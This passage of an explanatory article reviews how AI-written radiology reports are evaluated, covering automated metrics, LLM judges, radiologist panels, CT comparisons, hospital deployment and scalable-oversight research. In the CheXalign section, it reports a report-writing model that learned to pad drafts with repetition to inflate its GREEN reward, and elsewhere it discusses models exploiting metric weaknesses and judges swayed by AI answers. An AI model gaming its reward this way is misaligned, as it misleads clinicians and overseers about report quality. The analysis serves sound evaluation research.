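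The researchers also had the Llama model insert errors into reference reports and scored each altered report against the original. GREEN fell by 0.08 with one error, 0.13 with two and 0.61 with several. BERTScore fell by only about 0.02 even with several. Nobody independently checked that the inserted errors or the rephrasings were as intended, so the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Clinical experts then rated 175 drafts on which the metrics disagreed most. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.70 for GREEN and 0.53 for RadGraph F1. It was negative for CRG, which tended to score the better drafts lower, even though its scores had barely changed when reports were rephrased. Stability under rephrasing therefore doesn't show that a metric ranks reports correctly, since a metric that gave every report the same score would be perfectly stable. The correlations might differ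 for ordinary drafts, on which the metrics agree more.

### Serious errors and harmless differences

*ReEvalMed* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether metrics can separate serious errors from harmless differences. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, made 400 altered versions of chest X-ray reports, each changing one aspect, such as location, severity or negation. Half of the changes were clinically significant errors, such as turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one, and half were harmless, such as putting a breathing tube 0.9 cm instead of 1 cm from the point where the windpipe divides. Clinicians reviewed every pair of original and altered reports.

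*Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the same 400 pairs to test more metrics and several general-purpose language models. The researchers converted each metric's score into a verdict of "significant" or "harmless", using the cutoff that gave the best balance on these pairs. The language models gave verdicts directly. The first two columns of figures below are average scores out of 100 from the first study, and the last two are from the second.

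| Metric or judge | Score with a significant error | Score with a harmless change | Significant errors caught | Harmless changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 78.5 | 41.9 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 81.4 | 58.6 | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| RaTEScore | 89.2 | 76.4 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| CheXbert F1 | 87.7 | 90.4 | 47.0% | 49.0% |
| GREEN | 74.3 | 74.8 | 53.5% | 41.5% |
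| RadFact | not tested | not tested | 80.0% | 56.0% |
| FineRadScore | not tested | not tested | 86.5% | 68.5% |
| CRIMSON | not tested | not tested | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | not tested | 98.5% | 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | not tested | 91.5% | 84.0% |

Random guessing would get about 50% in each of the last two columns. BLEU does much worse because it usually scores the reports with serious errors higher than the harmless rewrites. Much of this comes from how Li and colleagues built the test. They left a lot of unchanged text around each serious error but often removed it around the harmless changes, so that a metric could not do well by measuring overall similarity. The results for BLEU and RadGraph F1 therefore show that shared text can hide a dangerous error, but not that these metrics would usually rank worse real drafts above better ones.

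GPT-5.1 caught nearly all the serious errors but also called more than half of the harmless changes significant. Most of the other language models that Lu and colleagues tested were similarly strict. When they asked GPT-5.1 to list the differences first and then judge each one separately, it accepted 69.5% of the harmless changes instead of 42.5%. The same procedure reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate from 84.0% to 51.0%, so it doesn't help every model.

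Training helped a small model, Qwen3-8B, more. Before training, it caught 96.5% of the serious errors but accepted only 8.0% of the harmless changes. After training on synthetic report pairs, it caught 78.5% of the errors and accepted 70.5% of the harmless changes. The synthetic pairs were based on descriptions of each error type that Claude had derived from the test examples, so the improvement may be smaller on other kinds of error.

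Some of the test's labels are debatable. *ReEvalMed* treats changing "A possible infiltrate is suggested" to "An infiltrate is likely present" as harmless, but some doctors might start antibiotics only after reading the second. Radiologists also disagreed about significance in MetricEval-BodyCT, so a judge that looks too strict on one test may have a different threshold from the clinicians who labelled it.

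### What a rewrite leaves unchanged

In these experiments, unlike in comparisons with radiologists' error counts, the researchers know in advance what should happen to the score. It should stay the same when only the wording changes and fall when a serious error is added. The researchers can therefore attribute an unwanted change to the metric rather than to a disagreement about the image.

But a rewritten reference keeps the original radiologist's interpretation, including any mistakes. In the invented case with two references, REREF could change "small left pleural effusion" to "small amount of fluid in the left pleural space", but not to "left basilar atelectasis", which the second radiologist wrote.

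The variation across rewrites is therefore no substitute for the variation between readers, and it isn't clear which would change a ranking more. A second reader might disagree about serious findings, but some of those differences would cancel out over thousands of reports. The effect of a house style wouldn't, because it shifts every report in the same direction. Comparing the two would require a test set whose images other radiologists had also read.

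### Training on GREEN

The same metrics can replace radiologists' ratings when researchers train report-writing models. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used CheXagent to write four drafts for each of about 80,000 studies. It used GREEN to score each draft against the reference report, then paired the highest-scoring draft with the lowest-scoring one. Training on these pairs made the model more likely to write reports like the higher-scoring draft.

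The reports became much longer. With the most common training method and the settings that gave the best GREEN score, average length rose from 55.8 words to 140.2, while the radiologists' reference reports averaged 58.4. Most of the added text was repetition, either word for word or in meaning.

GREEN's formula may explain why repetition could raise a draft's score. A draft with five matched findings and two significant errors scores 5/7, or 0.71. If the draft states each correct finding twice and the judge counts both statements, the score rises to 10/12, or 0.83, although the doctor learns nothing new. The preferred drafts in the training pairs were only 6.9% longer on average than the rejected ones, but training greatly amplified this bias.

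Hein and colleagues responded with a length-controlled version of GREEN. If a draft is longer than its reference, this version divides the score by the ratio of their lengths. When they used it to choose training settings, the average report length fell to 68.7 words. Repetition was also less of a problem with a newer model, CheXagent-2, whose reports grew from 46.8 words to 60.9, close to the length of the references.

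Training on BERTScore, a much cruder metric, did not produce the same link between length and score. It also raised CheXagent's average CheXbert F1 over the usual four versions from 47.9 to 53.7, while training on GREEN raised it to 51.4. Neither reward measured CheXbert F1 directly. With CheXagent-2, however, training on GREEN gave the higher average, 56.4 against 55.0 for BERTScore. The metric that agrees best with radiologists is therefore not always the best one to train on, perhaps because a model can exploit its weaknesses.

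Some of the improvement may be real. In one case, the trained CheXagent-2 reported small pleural effusions that the earlier version had missed. But only one radiologist reviewed the cases, and there were only three, too few to show whether the reports generally became more accurate.

### Several metrics in one reward

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, combined several metrics, which makes it harder for a model to gain by exploiting one. Their model, UniRG-CXR, first learned to imitate radiologists' reports. It then wrote 16 reports per case, and training favoured those with above-average rewards. In the first stage of this training, the reward was:

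0.370 × BERTScore + 0.253 × CheXbert vector similarity + 0.377 × RadGraph F1

The weights come from RadCliQ. The second stage added the term 0.5 × 1/(errors + 1), where CheXprompt, a language-model judge, counted the errors. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from the first-stage version.

The error term gives the largest gains for improving reports that are already nearly perfect. Removing a report's only error adds 0.25 to the reward, while going from five errors to four adds less than 0.02. A hospital might prefer to give the largest gains for improving the worst reports, because they may do the most harm.

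When the model was trained without the error term, CheXprompt's error count did not fall consistently, which suggests that matching the references more closely does not by itself make reports more accurate. With the term included, 14.8% of UniRG-CXR's reports had four or more errors, compared with 32.3% for MedVersa and 43.5% for MedGemma. CheXprompt's scores were also part of the reward, however, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an independent check.

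UniRG-CXR also led the *ReXrank* leaderboard in February 2026. The leaderboard ranks models by 1/RadCliQ-v1, which exaggerates differences near the top. On one dataset that Liu and colleagues held out of training, UniRG-CXR scored 2.01 and MedVersa 1.48, a lead of 36%. On RadCliQ-v1 itself, where lower is better, UniRG-CXR's score was about 26% lower, at 0.50 compared with 0.68. If a model's average RadCliQ-v1 fell below zero, as the average did in *ReXamine-Global* when drafts and references shared a style, the reciprocal would turn negative and an excellent model would drop to the bottom.

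As a more independent check, four radiologists used the current and previous X-rays to rate drafts from four models on a scale of 1 to 5 and count the errors.

| Model | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | Errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
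| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR did best on every measure, but its overall lead over GPT-5 is small, and the radiologists agreed only moderately with one another (an average correlation of 0.54). UniRG-CXR's lead in factual accuracy is more convincing. The radiologists also rated GPT-5 above MedVersa and MedGemma, but GPT-5 had worse RadCliQ-v1 scores than both on the two datasets that Liu and colleagues used to test the models on unfamiliar data. The X-rays were different, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but they are what one would expect if RadCliQ-v1 gives a capable model worse scores for not writing like the references.

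The radiologists' ratings show that the finished UniRG-CXR model is fairly good, but we can't tell from them how much of its quality came from training on the metrics, because the radiologists did not rate the version from before reinforcement learning.

Corbière and colleagues point out that padding a report does not improve a score that only counts errors, such as RadMatch's. But a model trained only to minimise that count might learn to report very little, since a blank report would have fewer significant errors than most CT models' reports.

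Training on reference-based rewards may also teach a model to leave out the true findings that radiologists tend to omit. In UniRG-CXR's drafts, the radiologists found three times as many significant omissions as significant false findings. The other models omitted even more, so the reward may not be the cause. Having radiologists rate the same model's drafts from before and after reinforcement learning, with the images available, would help show whether the reward contributes.

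## Judging reports against the image and in clinical use

When graders can see the image, they can credit an AI draft for a true finding that the radiologist left out. They can also grade the radiologist's report, unlabelled and mixed in with the AI's, which provides a human error rate to compare with the AI's. The graders' own readings then replace the reference report as the answer key, but graders disagree about images as other radiologists do.

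### Flamingo-CXR and its panel

*Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models* (Tanno, Barrett and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this kind, tested Flamingo-CXR, a report-writing model from Google. Sixteen radiologists in India judged reports on 554 chest X-rays, 304 from MIMIC-CXR and 250 from Indian hospitals. Two radiologists assessed each case. In one task, they saw the X-ray with the AI report and the original report, without knowing which was which, and chose the more useful one or called them equal. In the other, they saw a single report, marked any passage they disagreed with, judged whether the error was clinically significant and wrote a replacement.

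The radiologists rated the AI report as good as the original or better in 43% of the American cases and 60% of the Indian ones. Tanno and colleagues give more prominence to the finding that, in both datasets, at least one of the two radiologists took that view in more than 60% of cases. That standard is easy to meet, because if each radiologist independently accepted 40% of AI reports, at least one would accept 64% of them. The 2024 journal version of the study has different figures, which *ChestX-Transcribe*, a paper on another report-writing model, gives as 56.1% for intensive care and 77.7% for other inpatients and outpatients.

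The error-marking task in the 2023 version shows how much the comparison depends on where the reports come from.

| X-rays | Errors per AI report | Of these, significant | Errors per original report | Of these, significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian, normal | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Indian, abnormal | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| American, abnormal | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.10 |

The AI made fewer errors than radiologists on the Indian X-rays and about three times as many on the abnormal American ones, where the original reports are more detailed and less uniform. The human error rates are probably somewhat too high, because the radiologists who wrote the original reports had earlier X-rays and the graders had only one frontal image. The graders could mark a comparison with an earlier X-ray as an incorrect finding because they couldn't check it. Radiologists can therefore lose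 marks for using information the graders lacked, whereas reference-based grading penalizes the AI for lacking information that the radiologist had.

Tanno and colleagues also found that when at least one of the two reports on a case had a significant error, the other usually had none. This was true of 73% of such cases in the American data and 79% in the Indian data. They suggest that people and AI might therefore complement each other, but rare errors seldom coincide anyway. If 20% of AI reports and 10% of human reports contained significant errors, and the errors were independent, both reports would have one in only about 7% of the cases with any. The overlap in the American cases was 27%, which suggests that some X-rays are hard for both, or that some graders were strict with every report they saw.

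### What MAIRA-X's reviewers agreed on

Sharma and colleagues had nine radiologists review reports on 600 chest X-rays, with three reviewing each report. On average, the reviewers found a critical error in 4.6% of MAIRA-X's reports and 3.0% of the original reports. They accepted 79.4% of MAIRA-X's reports without changes, compared with 84.5% of the originals. Both gaps are too large to be due to chance, but small compared with those in the Flamingo-CXR study.

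The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Each reviewer gave a report 1 for a critical error, 2 for a minor one and 3 if it was acceptable. Kendall's W for these scores averaged 0.44, which Sharma and colleagues describe as moderate agreement. However, three people who scored reports at random would get a W of about 0.33, not 0. With three raters, W converts to the average rank correlation between pairs of raters as follows:

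average correlation = (3W − 1) / 2 = (3 × 0.44 − 1) / 2 = 0.16

The reviewers also flagged 671 individual items, each a sentence that needed changing or a report with something missing. Only 118 of these items (17.59%) were flagged by more than one reviewer. The share was 14.57% for original reports and 20.05% for AI reports.

Even this overstates how often the reviewers agreed. They were counted as agreeing if they had changed the same sentence, or had each added something to the same report, whatever they wrote. Two reviewers were counted as agreeing when their edits placed the disputed catheter tip in different veins. So were two who each added a sentence to another report, one noting a healed arm fracture and the other ruling out free air under the diaphragm.

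Still, the reviewers flagged the same sentences more often than chance would predict. They accepted more than 97% of all sentences. If three reviewers had each independently flagged 2.5% of sentences, only about 2.5% of the flagged sentences would have been flagged by more than one of them. Some errors were evidently plain to several reviewers, but most flags reflected one radiologist's opinion.

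The three most senior radiologists then re-examined every case in which anyone had reported a critical error, and decided by majority. The share of reports without critical errors rose from 95.3% to 96.9% for MAIRA-X and from 97.0% to 98.8% for the originals. The gap in percentage points barely changed, but AI reports went from being about 1.6 times as likely as originals to contain a critical error to about 2.6 times as likely. The re-examination could only lower the error counts, because nobody looked again at the reports that all three reviewers had passed.

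### An AI that graders preferred to radiologists

Later panels have reached very different verdicts. In Brisbane, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues had three consultant radiologists compare AI and original reports on 120 chest X-rays for *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*. The team also developed the report-writing model CXRMate-2. The radiologists preferred the AI report or had no preference in 43% of 360 comparisons. They tended to favour the original for accuracy and completeness, and the AI report for readability. All three gave the same answer on only 36% of the X-rays (kappa 0.128).

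Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, found that one of five AI models did better than radiologists. They studied 478 patients who came to a Seoul emergency department with fever or breathing problems. Three thoracic radiologists graded six reports on each patient's X-ray, one from a radiologist and five from the AI models, in random order and with the image on screen. They used RADPEER, whose worst grade, 3b, means an inexcusable error that probably matters to the patient.

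| Source of report | Median length in words | Graded 3b | Acceptable with at most minor revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRead | 10 | 5.3% | 84.5% |
| Radiologists | 5 | 13.9% | 74.3% |
| MedGemma | 275 | 16.8% | 71.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 19 | 24.5% | 65.6% |
| MedVersa | 46 | 25.9% | 63.7% |
| Lingshu | 32 | 43.0% | 41.1% |

AIRead's lead over the radiologists is large, but there are reasons for caution. The research team included someone from Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead. For part of the study period, a national doctors' strike left senior radiologists covering the emergency department on top of their usual work. The radiologists' reports were also extremely short, as is customary in Korea. A five-word report omits a lot, so a grader looking at the image may count a finding as missed when the radiologist saw it but didn't mention it. Length may also have revealed who wrote some of the reports,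 since a grader would not mistake a 275-word report for a Korean radiologist's.

The comparison also disadvantaged some of the other models. MAIRA-2 can use a side view, an earlier X-ray and the reason for the examination, but every model received only a single frontal image.

The graders agreed poorly on which reports were bad. For grade 3b, Lim and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.389 across all reports, 0.210 for the radiologists' reports and 0.069 for AIRead's. All three graders agreed on whether to give a 3b for 86.0% of AIRead's reports, but they gave that grade so rarely that they would have agreed on about 85% by chance. They therefore agreed that AIRead seldom makes serious errors but hardly agreed on which of its reports contained them. Their agreement on clarity of language was worse than chance, partly because one grader consistently marked down MedGemma's long lists.

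The result can also depend on how "acceptable" is defined. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes a study in which seven thoracic radiologists assessed reports on X-rays from 1,539 people. The study could compare AI reports with radiologists' reports for patients outside intensive care. In that group, 88.4% of AI reports and 89.2% of radiologists' reports were acceptable with at most minor revision, but 66.8% of AI reports and 75.7% of radiologists' reports were acceptable with no revision. Most of the radiologists surveyed did not think the AI reports were reliable enough to replace a radiologist's.

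### Radiologists and oncologists want different impressions

All these graders were radiologists, but other doctors act on the reports. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Phadke, Suresh and colleagues asked both groups about the impression, the part of a report that most readers see. They took 200 CT reports from a Florida cancer centre and had two AI systems each write a new impression for every report. One was a commercial system from Rad AI, trained on several years of reports by the same four radiologists who had written the originals. The other was GPT-4.1 with detailed instructions. Both worked from the radiologist's findings section without seeing the images, so the study tests only how well they summarise findings.

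The evaluators did not know who or what had written each impression. The table gives the share of cases in which each group preferred each version, calculated from the differences that Phadke and colleagues report.

| Evaluators | Original | Rad AI's system | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four original authors | 52.5% | 43.5% | 4.0% |
| Three other radiologists | 42.5% | 43.8% | 13.8% |
| Three oncologists | 30.4% | 35.8% | 33.8% |

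The radiologists who wrote the original impressions almost never chose GPT-4.1's, which averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for their own. The oncologists chose GPT-4.1's about a third of the time and rated them slightly clearer than the others, though no more useful. A developer who relied on the radiologists' choices would reject a style of impression that its intended readers seem to like as much as any other. But there were only three oncologists, all from one hospital, so more would need to be asked before drawing conclusions about oncologists in general.

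Rad AI funded the study, and several of the researchers worked for it or held contracts with it, so the results for its own system warrant caution. This conflict of interest seems less likely to explain why radiologists and oncologists disagreed about GPT-4.1.

Forty cases in each of the last two groups had two evaluators, so Phadke and colleagues could measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Among the other radiologists, alpha was 0.67 on whether an impression was concise but only 0.03 on whether it was correct. Nearly every impression got full marks for correctness, and alpha can be low when one answer dominates. Still, the low alpha means that in the few cases where one radiologist marked an impression down, the other usually did not. Among the oncologists, alpha on clinical usefulness was −0.09.

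### What a CT scan can settle

One way to get around these disagreements is to check reports against a better test. Every patient in the Seoul study had a CT scan on the same day as the X-ray. After the grading, one of the three thoracic radiologists read each CT for a fixed list of abnormalities, and software extracted the same abnormalities from the X-ray reports. The table compares radiologists with AIRead, using figures calculated from Lim and colleagues' published counts.

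| Abnormality | Patients who had it on CT | Radiologists reported it | AIRead reported it | Radiologists' false alarms | AIRead's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 257 | 156 | 200 | 33 | 65 |
| Pleural effusion | 202 | 87 | 138 | 7 | 22 |
| Nodule or mass | 112 | 23 | 41 | 11 | 46 |
| Enlarged heart | 75 | 16 | 65 | 7 | 89 |

The scans support the graders' view that AIRead misses less. But AIRead also raised more false alarms for all four abnormalities, which the panel's overall grades do not show. The tradeoff looks good for effusions, where AIRead found 51 more and raised 15 more false alarms. It is much worse for enlarged hearts, where AIRead found 49 more and raised 82 more false alarms. The study that ReachMD describes found a similar pattern for abnormalities that need attention. The AI's sensitivity (the share of real abnormalities it reported) was 81.2%, against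 59.4% for radiologists. Its specificity (the share of people without an abnormality whom it correctly cleared) was 81.0%, against 93.6% for radiologists. Among 1,000 people, 100 of them with such an abnormality, the AI would find 22 more and raise about 113 more false alarms.

A CT scan can show that a heart is enlarged, but not whether a radiologist who didn't mention it missed it or thought it irrelevant to a patient with a fever. CT also can't show whether an abnormality was visible on the X-ray. In the Seoul study, 59 patients had fluid around the heart on CT, and neither the radiologists nor four of the five models mentioned it in any of their reports. Ten patients had miliary nodules, tiny spots scattered through the lungs, which no radiologist or model mentioned. If all these omissions counted as errors, the error count would reflect the limits of X-rays more than the quality of the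 reports.

The CT reading is itself one radiologist's opinion. Radiologists would seldom disagree about a large effusion or a pneumothorax on CT, but they could more easily disagree about a faint haze.

Tissue samples can confirm a cancer, as they did in the lung-nodule study by Wu and colleagues, but doctors take them only from abnormalities that already look suspicious. They will almost never sample a harmless scar that one radiologist reported and another ignored. Later scans can reveal a cancer that everyone missed, but the tumour may have been absent or invisible on the first image. No biopsy or follow-up scan can determine whether a report should have said "moderate" instead of "small", or whether it should have mentioned an old rib fracture.

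Outside standards also bias the sample, because only some patients have the second test. Suppose 100 patients have pneumonia and the X-ray reports identify 60 of them. If doctors order CT for 90% of those 60 but only 30% of the other 40, the study will include 54 identified cases and 12 missed ones, so the reports will appear to identify 82% of pneumonias instead of 60%. In an emergency department, the bias may go the other way, since doctors also order CT when an X-ray looks normal but the patient is plainly ill.

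The Seoul patients were not typical of people who have chest X-rays, since only 16.3% had a normal CT. Lim and colleagues add that some radiologists may have finished the X-ray report after seeing the CT, which would inflate the radiologists' results. So the scans are good evidence about how the models compare on sick patients, but weaker evidence about how any of them would do in routine screening.

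### RadRef and a model's beliefs about the image

CT scans and panels of radiologists are too expensive to use for every draft. RadRef, from Schwartz and colleagues, is a reference-free metric that needs only the X-ray, the draft and the reason for the examination. It compares the draft with another AI model's interpretation of the image.

The method starts with a list of 69 findings. For each one, RadRef asks the vision model MedGemma-27B two opposite questions, whether the finding is present and whether the chest is free of it, and averages the answers into a probability. Asking both ways protects against a model that tends to say yes to everything, because two yeses give a probability near 0.5. A second model, RadVLM, writes five free descriptions of the X-ray. If four of the five mention a finding, the belief in it is at least 0.8. A language model then sorts the draft's claims, and each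 finding earns credit as follows:

- If the draft states the finding, credit = belief − 0.75.
- If the draft denies the finding, credit = 0.25 − belief.
- If the draft does not mention the finding, credit = 0.

RadRef gives more weight to findings relevant to the reason for the examination and to beliefs far from 0.5. It then divides the total by the highest total any report on that X-ray could earn before a final discount for uncertainty. A draft that omits a finding the model is confident about therefore misses the chance to earn credit for it, although RadRef subtracts nothing for the omission.

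In one case, the belief was 0.80 for a pleural effusion, 0.36 for a widened mediastinum (the central part of the chest), and 0.02 for a pneumothorax. The radiologist reported the effusion, which added 0.05 before weighting. MAIRA-2's draft left it out and reported a widened mediastinum, which subtracted 0.39. Both reports ruled out a pneumothorax, which added 0.23 to each. Across all findings, the radiologist's report scored 0.20 and MAIRA-2's scored 0.04.

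To test RadRef on AI drafts, two radiologists marked omissions and false findings in 200 reports on 100 X-rays. Each X-ray had its original report and a draft from one of two models, unlabelled and in random order. Schwartz and colleagues then checked which report on each X-ray had fewer omissions. The two radiologists' rankings agreed with each other at a tau-b of 0.386, and RadRef's agreed with the average of their counts at 0.295. The margins of error overlap widely (0.20 to 0.55 for the radiologists and 0.10 to 0.47 for RadRef), so RadRef may be no worse than a second radiologist at this task. But the comparison slightly favours RadRef, because the average of two readers' counts is less noisy than one reader's.

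The intraclass correlation for a single reader's total error count was 0.21, so only about a fifth of the variation in the counts came from real differences between reports. When Schwartz and colleagues ranked only the AI drafts, across different X-rays, and adjusted the counts to fit the marking instructions, RadRef agreed with one radiologist on 64.1% of pairs. It agreed with the other on 53.0%, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

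One objection to RadRef is that it replaces a fallible radiologist with a fallible model, and the evidence for this is fairly strong. RadRef agreed with radiologists on ReXVal 73.1% of the time when MedGemma-27B supplied the beliefs, but 68.6% with another large model and 43.3% with a small version of MedGemma, which is worse than chance. In a set of 500 X-rays, RadRef scored 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports below zero, the score for a blank page. Some of those reports may have been poor, but nobody checked, and it is hard to believe that nearly a quarter were worse than no report at all.

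Judging reports against the image also still depends on radiologists' reports. Schwartz and colleagues measured the accuracy of the model's beliefs against findings taken from those reports, not against independent readings of the images. MedGemma learned to write chest X-ray reports mainly from MIMIC-CXR, so it may have picked up the habits of the radiologists there, including what they leave out. If a hospital used MedGemma both to write drafts and to check them, the model would tend to make the same mistakes in both tasks and so approve its own errors.

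RadRef still has uses. Its agreement with the radiologists fell when Schwartz and colleagues scored reports against other patients' X-rays, so it does use the image. It can detect a finding that both the draft and the reference omit, which no comparison of two texts can do, and it can be run before a radiologist has written anything. It does not check which side a finding is on, how severe it is or whether it has changed. It therefore seems good enough to select drafts for closer review, but not to approve the rest.

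### AI drafts in a working hospital

In clinical use, a radiologist corrects and signs the AI's draft, so the quality of the final report matters more than that of the draft. Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists in an American academic health system could use AI drafts when reporting X-rays of the chest and other parts of the body. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, *JAMA Network Open*, 2025) compared 11,980 X-rays reported with a draft to 11,980 reported without one, matched by whether they showed the chest.

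Reporting averaged 159.8 seconds with a draft and 189.2 seconds without, a saving of 15.5%. Peer reviewers assessed 800 of the studies and found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or text quality. The model also screened 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed attention. It flagged 72.7% of these pneumothoraces, with very few false alarms (99.9% specificity).

This is better evidence about practical value than any score on a test set, because the radiologists were doing their normal work. But the study was not randomised, so the two sets of X-rays may have differed in ways that the matching did not remove. The peer review could also have missed a small change in serious errors. If 3% of unaided reports and 4% of assisted ones contained a critical error, two groups of 400 would contain about 12 and 16 such reports, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

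### Error, preference or influence

Hospitals that use AI drafts record every change radiologists make to them, and these edits could also be used to grade the drafts without extra work. *RADAR* (2026), not the report-writing model of the same name, uses similar data, the edits that attending radiologists (the senior doctors who sign the final reports) made to trainees' reports. An attending radiologist may edit a report to add a missed fracture, to teach the trainee a better phrase or out of habit, and only the first shows that the trainee misread the image.

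In the MAIRA-X study, reviewers changed 20.6% of the AI reports but found critical errors in only 4.6%. They also changed 15.4% of the original reports, which a radiologist had already signed. So if a hospital's radiologists edit 20% of AI drafts, it doesn't follow that 20% of the drafts are wrong, since they might edit nearly as many of one another's reports. Preferences about detail probably explain many of these changes. In the study by Phadke and colleagues, half of the reasons evaluators gave for preferring one impression over another concerned the amount of detail.

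An edit does not always improve the report either. Tanno and colleagues had radiologists correct AI reports, then asked other radiologists to compare the corrected versions with the originals. At least one of two radiologists rated the corrected report as good or better in 66% of the American cases and 80% of the Indian ones, up from 54% and 63% before correction. But some corrections were careless, such as one that replaced a whole sentence with the word "Cardiomegaly".

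It is also hard to interpret a lack of edits, since a radiologist may accept a statement only because it is in the draft. Second readers of CT scans disagree less often when they know what is in the first report. It is unclear how strong this effect is with AI drafts, and Tanno and colleagues note that doctors can be too critical of AI as well as too trusting. But a draft that sways its reviewer would lead to faster reporting and few corrections, which are the results a hospital hopes to see. Peer review of the finished reports may not reveal the problem, because the peer reviewer also starts from someone else's text.

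## What this implies for overseeing AI work that experts dispute

Researchers usually test scalable oversight methods on tasks whose answers they know. People who grade radiology reports rarely have such answers, because radiologists can disagree with the AI's draft, the reference report and one another, and often no later test shows who was right.

### Tests with an answer key

Several methods aim to let a weaker judge supervise a stronger AI system. In critique, a model lists the flaws it finds in a piece of work, and a person or another model uses the list to judge the work. In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers and the judge picks a winner. Debate should work if true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model learns to write solutions that a weaker model can check.

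To test such a method, researchers need questions with known answers, a judge who doesn't know them, and an AI system that outperforms the judge but still makes mistakes. They then measure how often the judge reaches the right verdict with and without the method. The verdict is usually only whether a solution is right or wrong, so a judge can be correct for a bad reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that a method that succeeds this way may fail on harder problems. They built five datasets that also record what is wrong with flawed solutions.

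The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. Models first had to label a solution, or a sentence or argument within it, as correct or flawed. They then had to describe the error, and a Claude model checked whether the description matched the expert's. The table shows some results.

| Material | Correct or flawed: best model's F1 | Experts' F1 | Error identified: best model | Experts |
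|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 0.92 | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about computer code | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasons | not tested | not tested | 40% | 26% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better. The best model looks far better than a clinician on the exam questions but about equal to clinicians on surgery. This may be partly because the exam baseline was a single clinician, while the surgery baseline was a majority vote of three. The questions also differed, so we can't tell from the two rows how much the extra clinicians helped.

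The last row is the closest to grading a disputed report, because the judge has to find the fault in an argument whose conclusion is right. The experts identified the recorded error only 26% of the time, and Recchia and colleagues suspect that some of these arguments have no single error that everyone would name. They saw a milder version of this in mathematics and science. When they gave OpenAI's o3 model both the correct solution and the flawed one, it agreed with the solutions' authors about the first error in 90% of the mathematics problems and 79% of the science problems. So there can be some doubt about where a solution goes wrong even when the correct answer is known.

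The datasets also leave out much of the disagreement. For law, surgery and Lojban, Recchia and colleagues kept a sentence only if a majority of experts agreed that it was correct or agreed that it was flawed. If several experts had described the error in an answer to an exam question, only the main annotator's description counted. A model that named a different but genuine error could therefore lose the point, as can happen when a radiology report is graded against a single reference report. These choices are reasonable for a first test, but passing it mostly shows that an oversight method works where experts agree.

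### Judges who see the AI's answer first

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can check an AI system that they know is usually right. They recruited 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up.

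Participants who received the suggestions chose the right answer 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Their research made them more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts later judged that only 39% of the suggestions would have led a non-expert towards the right answer.

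The same paper casts doubt on an earlier finding by Bowman and colleagues that people working with a language model did better than either alone. On the factual questions in that experiment, participants who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and participants did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model. Harder questions may also have prompted longer conversations, which would produce the same pattern. But if Recchia and colleagues are right, people working with the model could outscore both the model and people working alone without checking the model's work, and that advantage would disappear once the model knew everything the person knew.

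These results are about non-experts and very simple forms of help. Recchia and colleagues did not test a full debate, and they say their results reveal little about the promise of scalable oversight in general. A radiologist with the image on screen is much better placed to judge AI work than a freelancer looking up surgical complications. But seeing a report first can sway radiologists too, so a hospital that wants to know how good its AI drafts are should have them read at least a sample of the images before seeing the drafts.

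### Agreement with one expert cannot show that an AI is better

When one radiologist's report is the answer key, a perfect AI can score lower than one that copies the radiologist's mistakes. So no score on such a test can show that an AI reads X-rays better than radiologists do.

A test set contains reports by many radiologists, whose individual lapses cancel out. An AI that matches these reports more closely than other radiologists would may therefore have learned to avoid such lapses, which would be a real improvement. But mistakes and omissions that most radiologists share do not cancel out, and an AI that avoids them gets a lower score. Evidence that an AI is better than radiologists has to come from a source other than their reports, such as the CT scans in the Seoul study.

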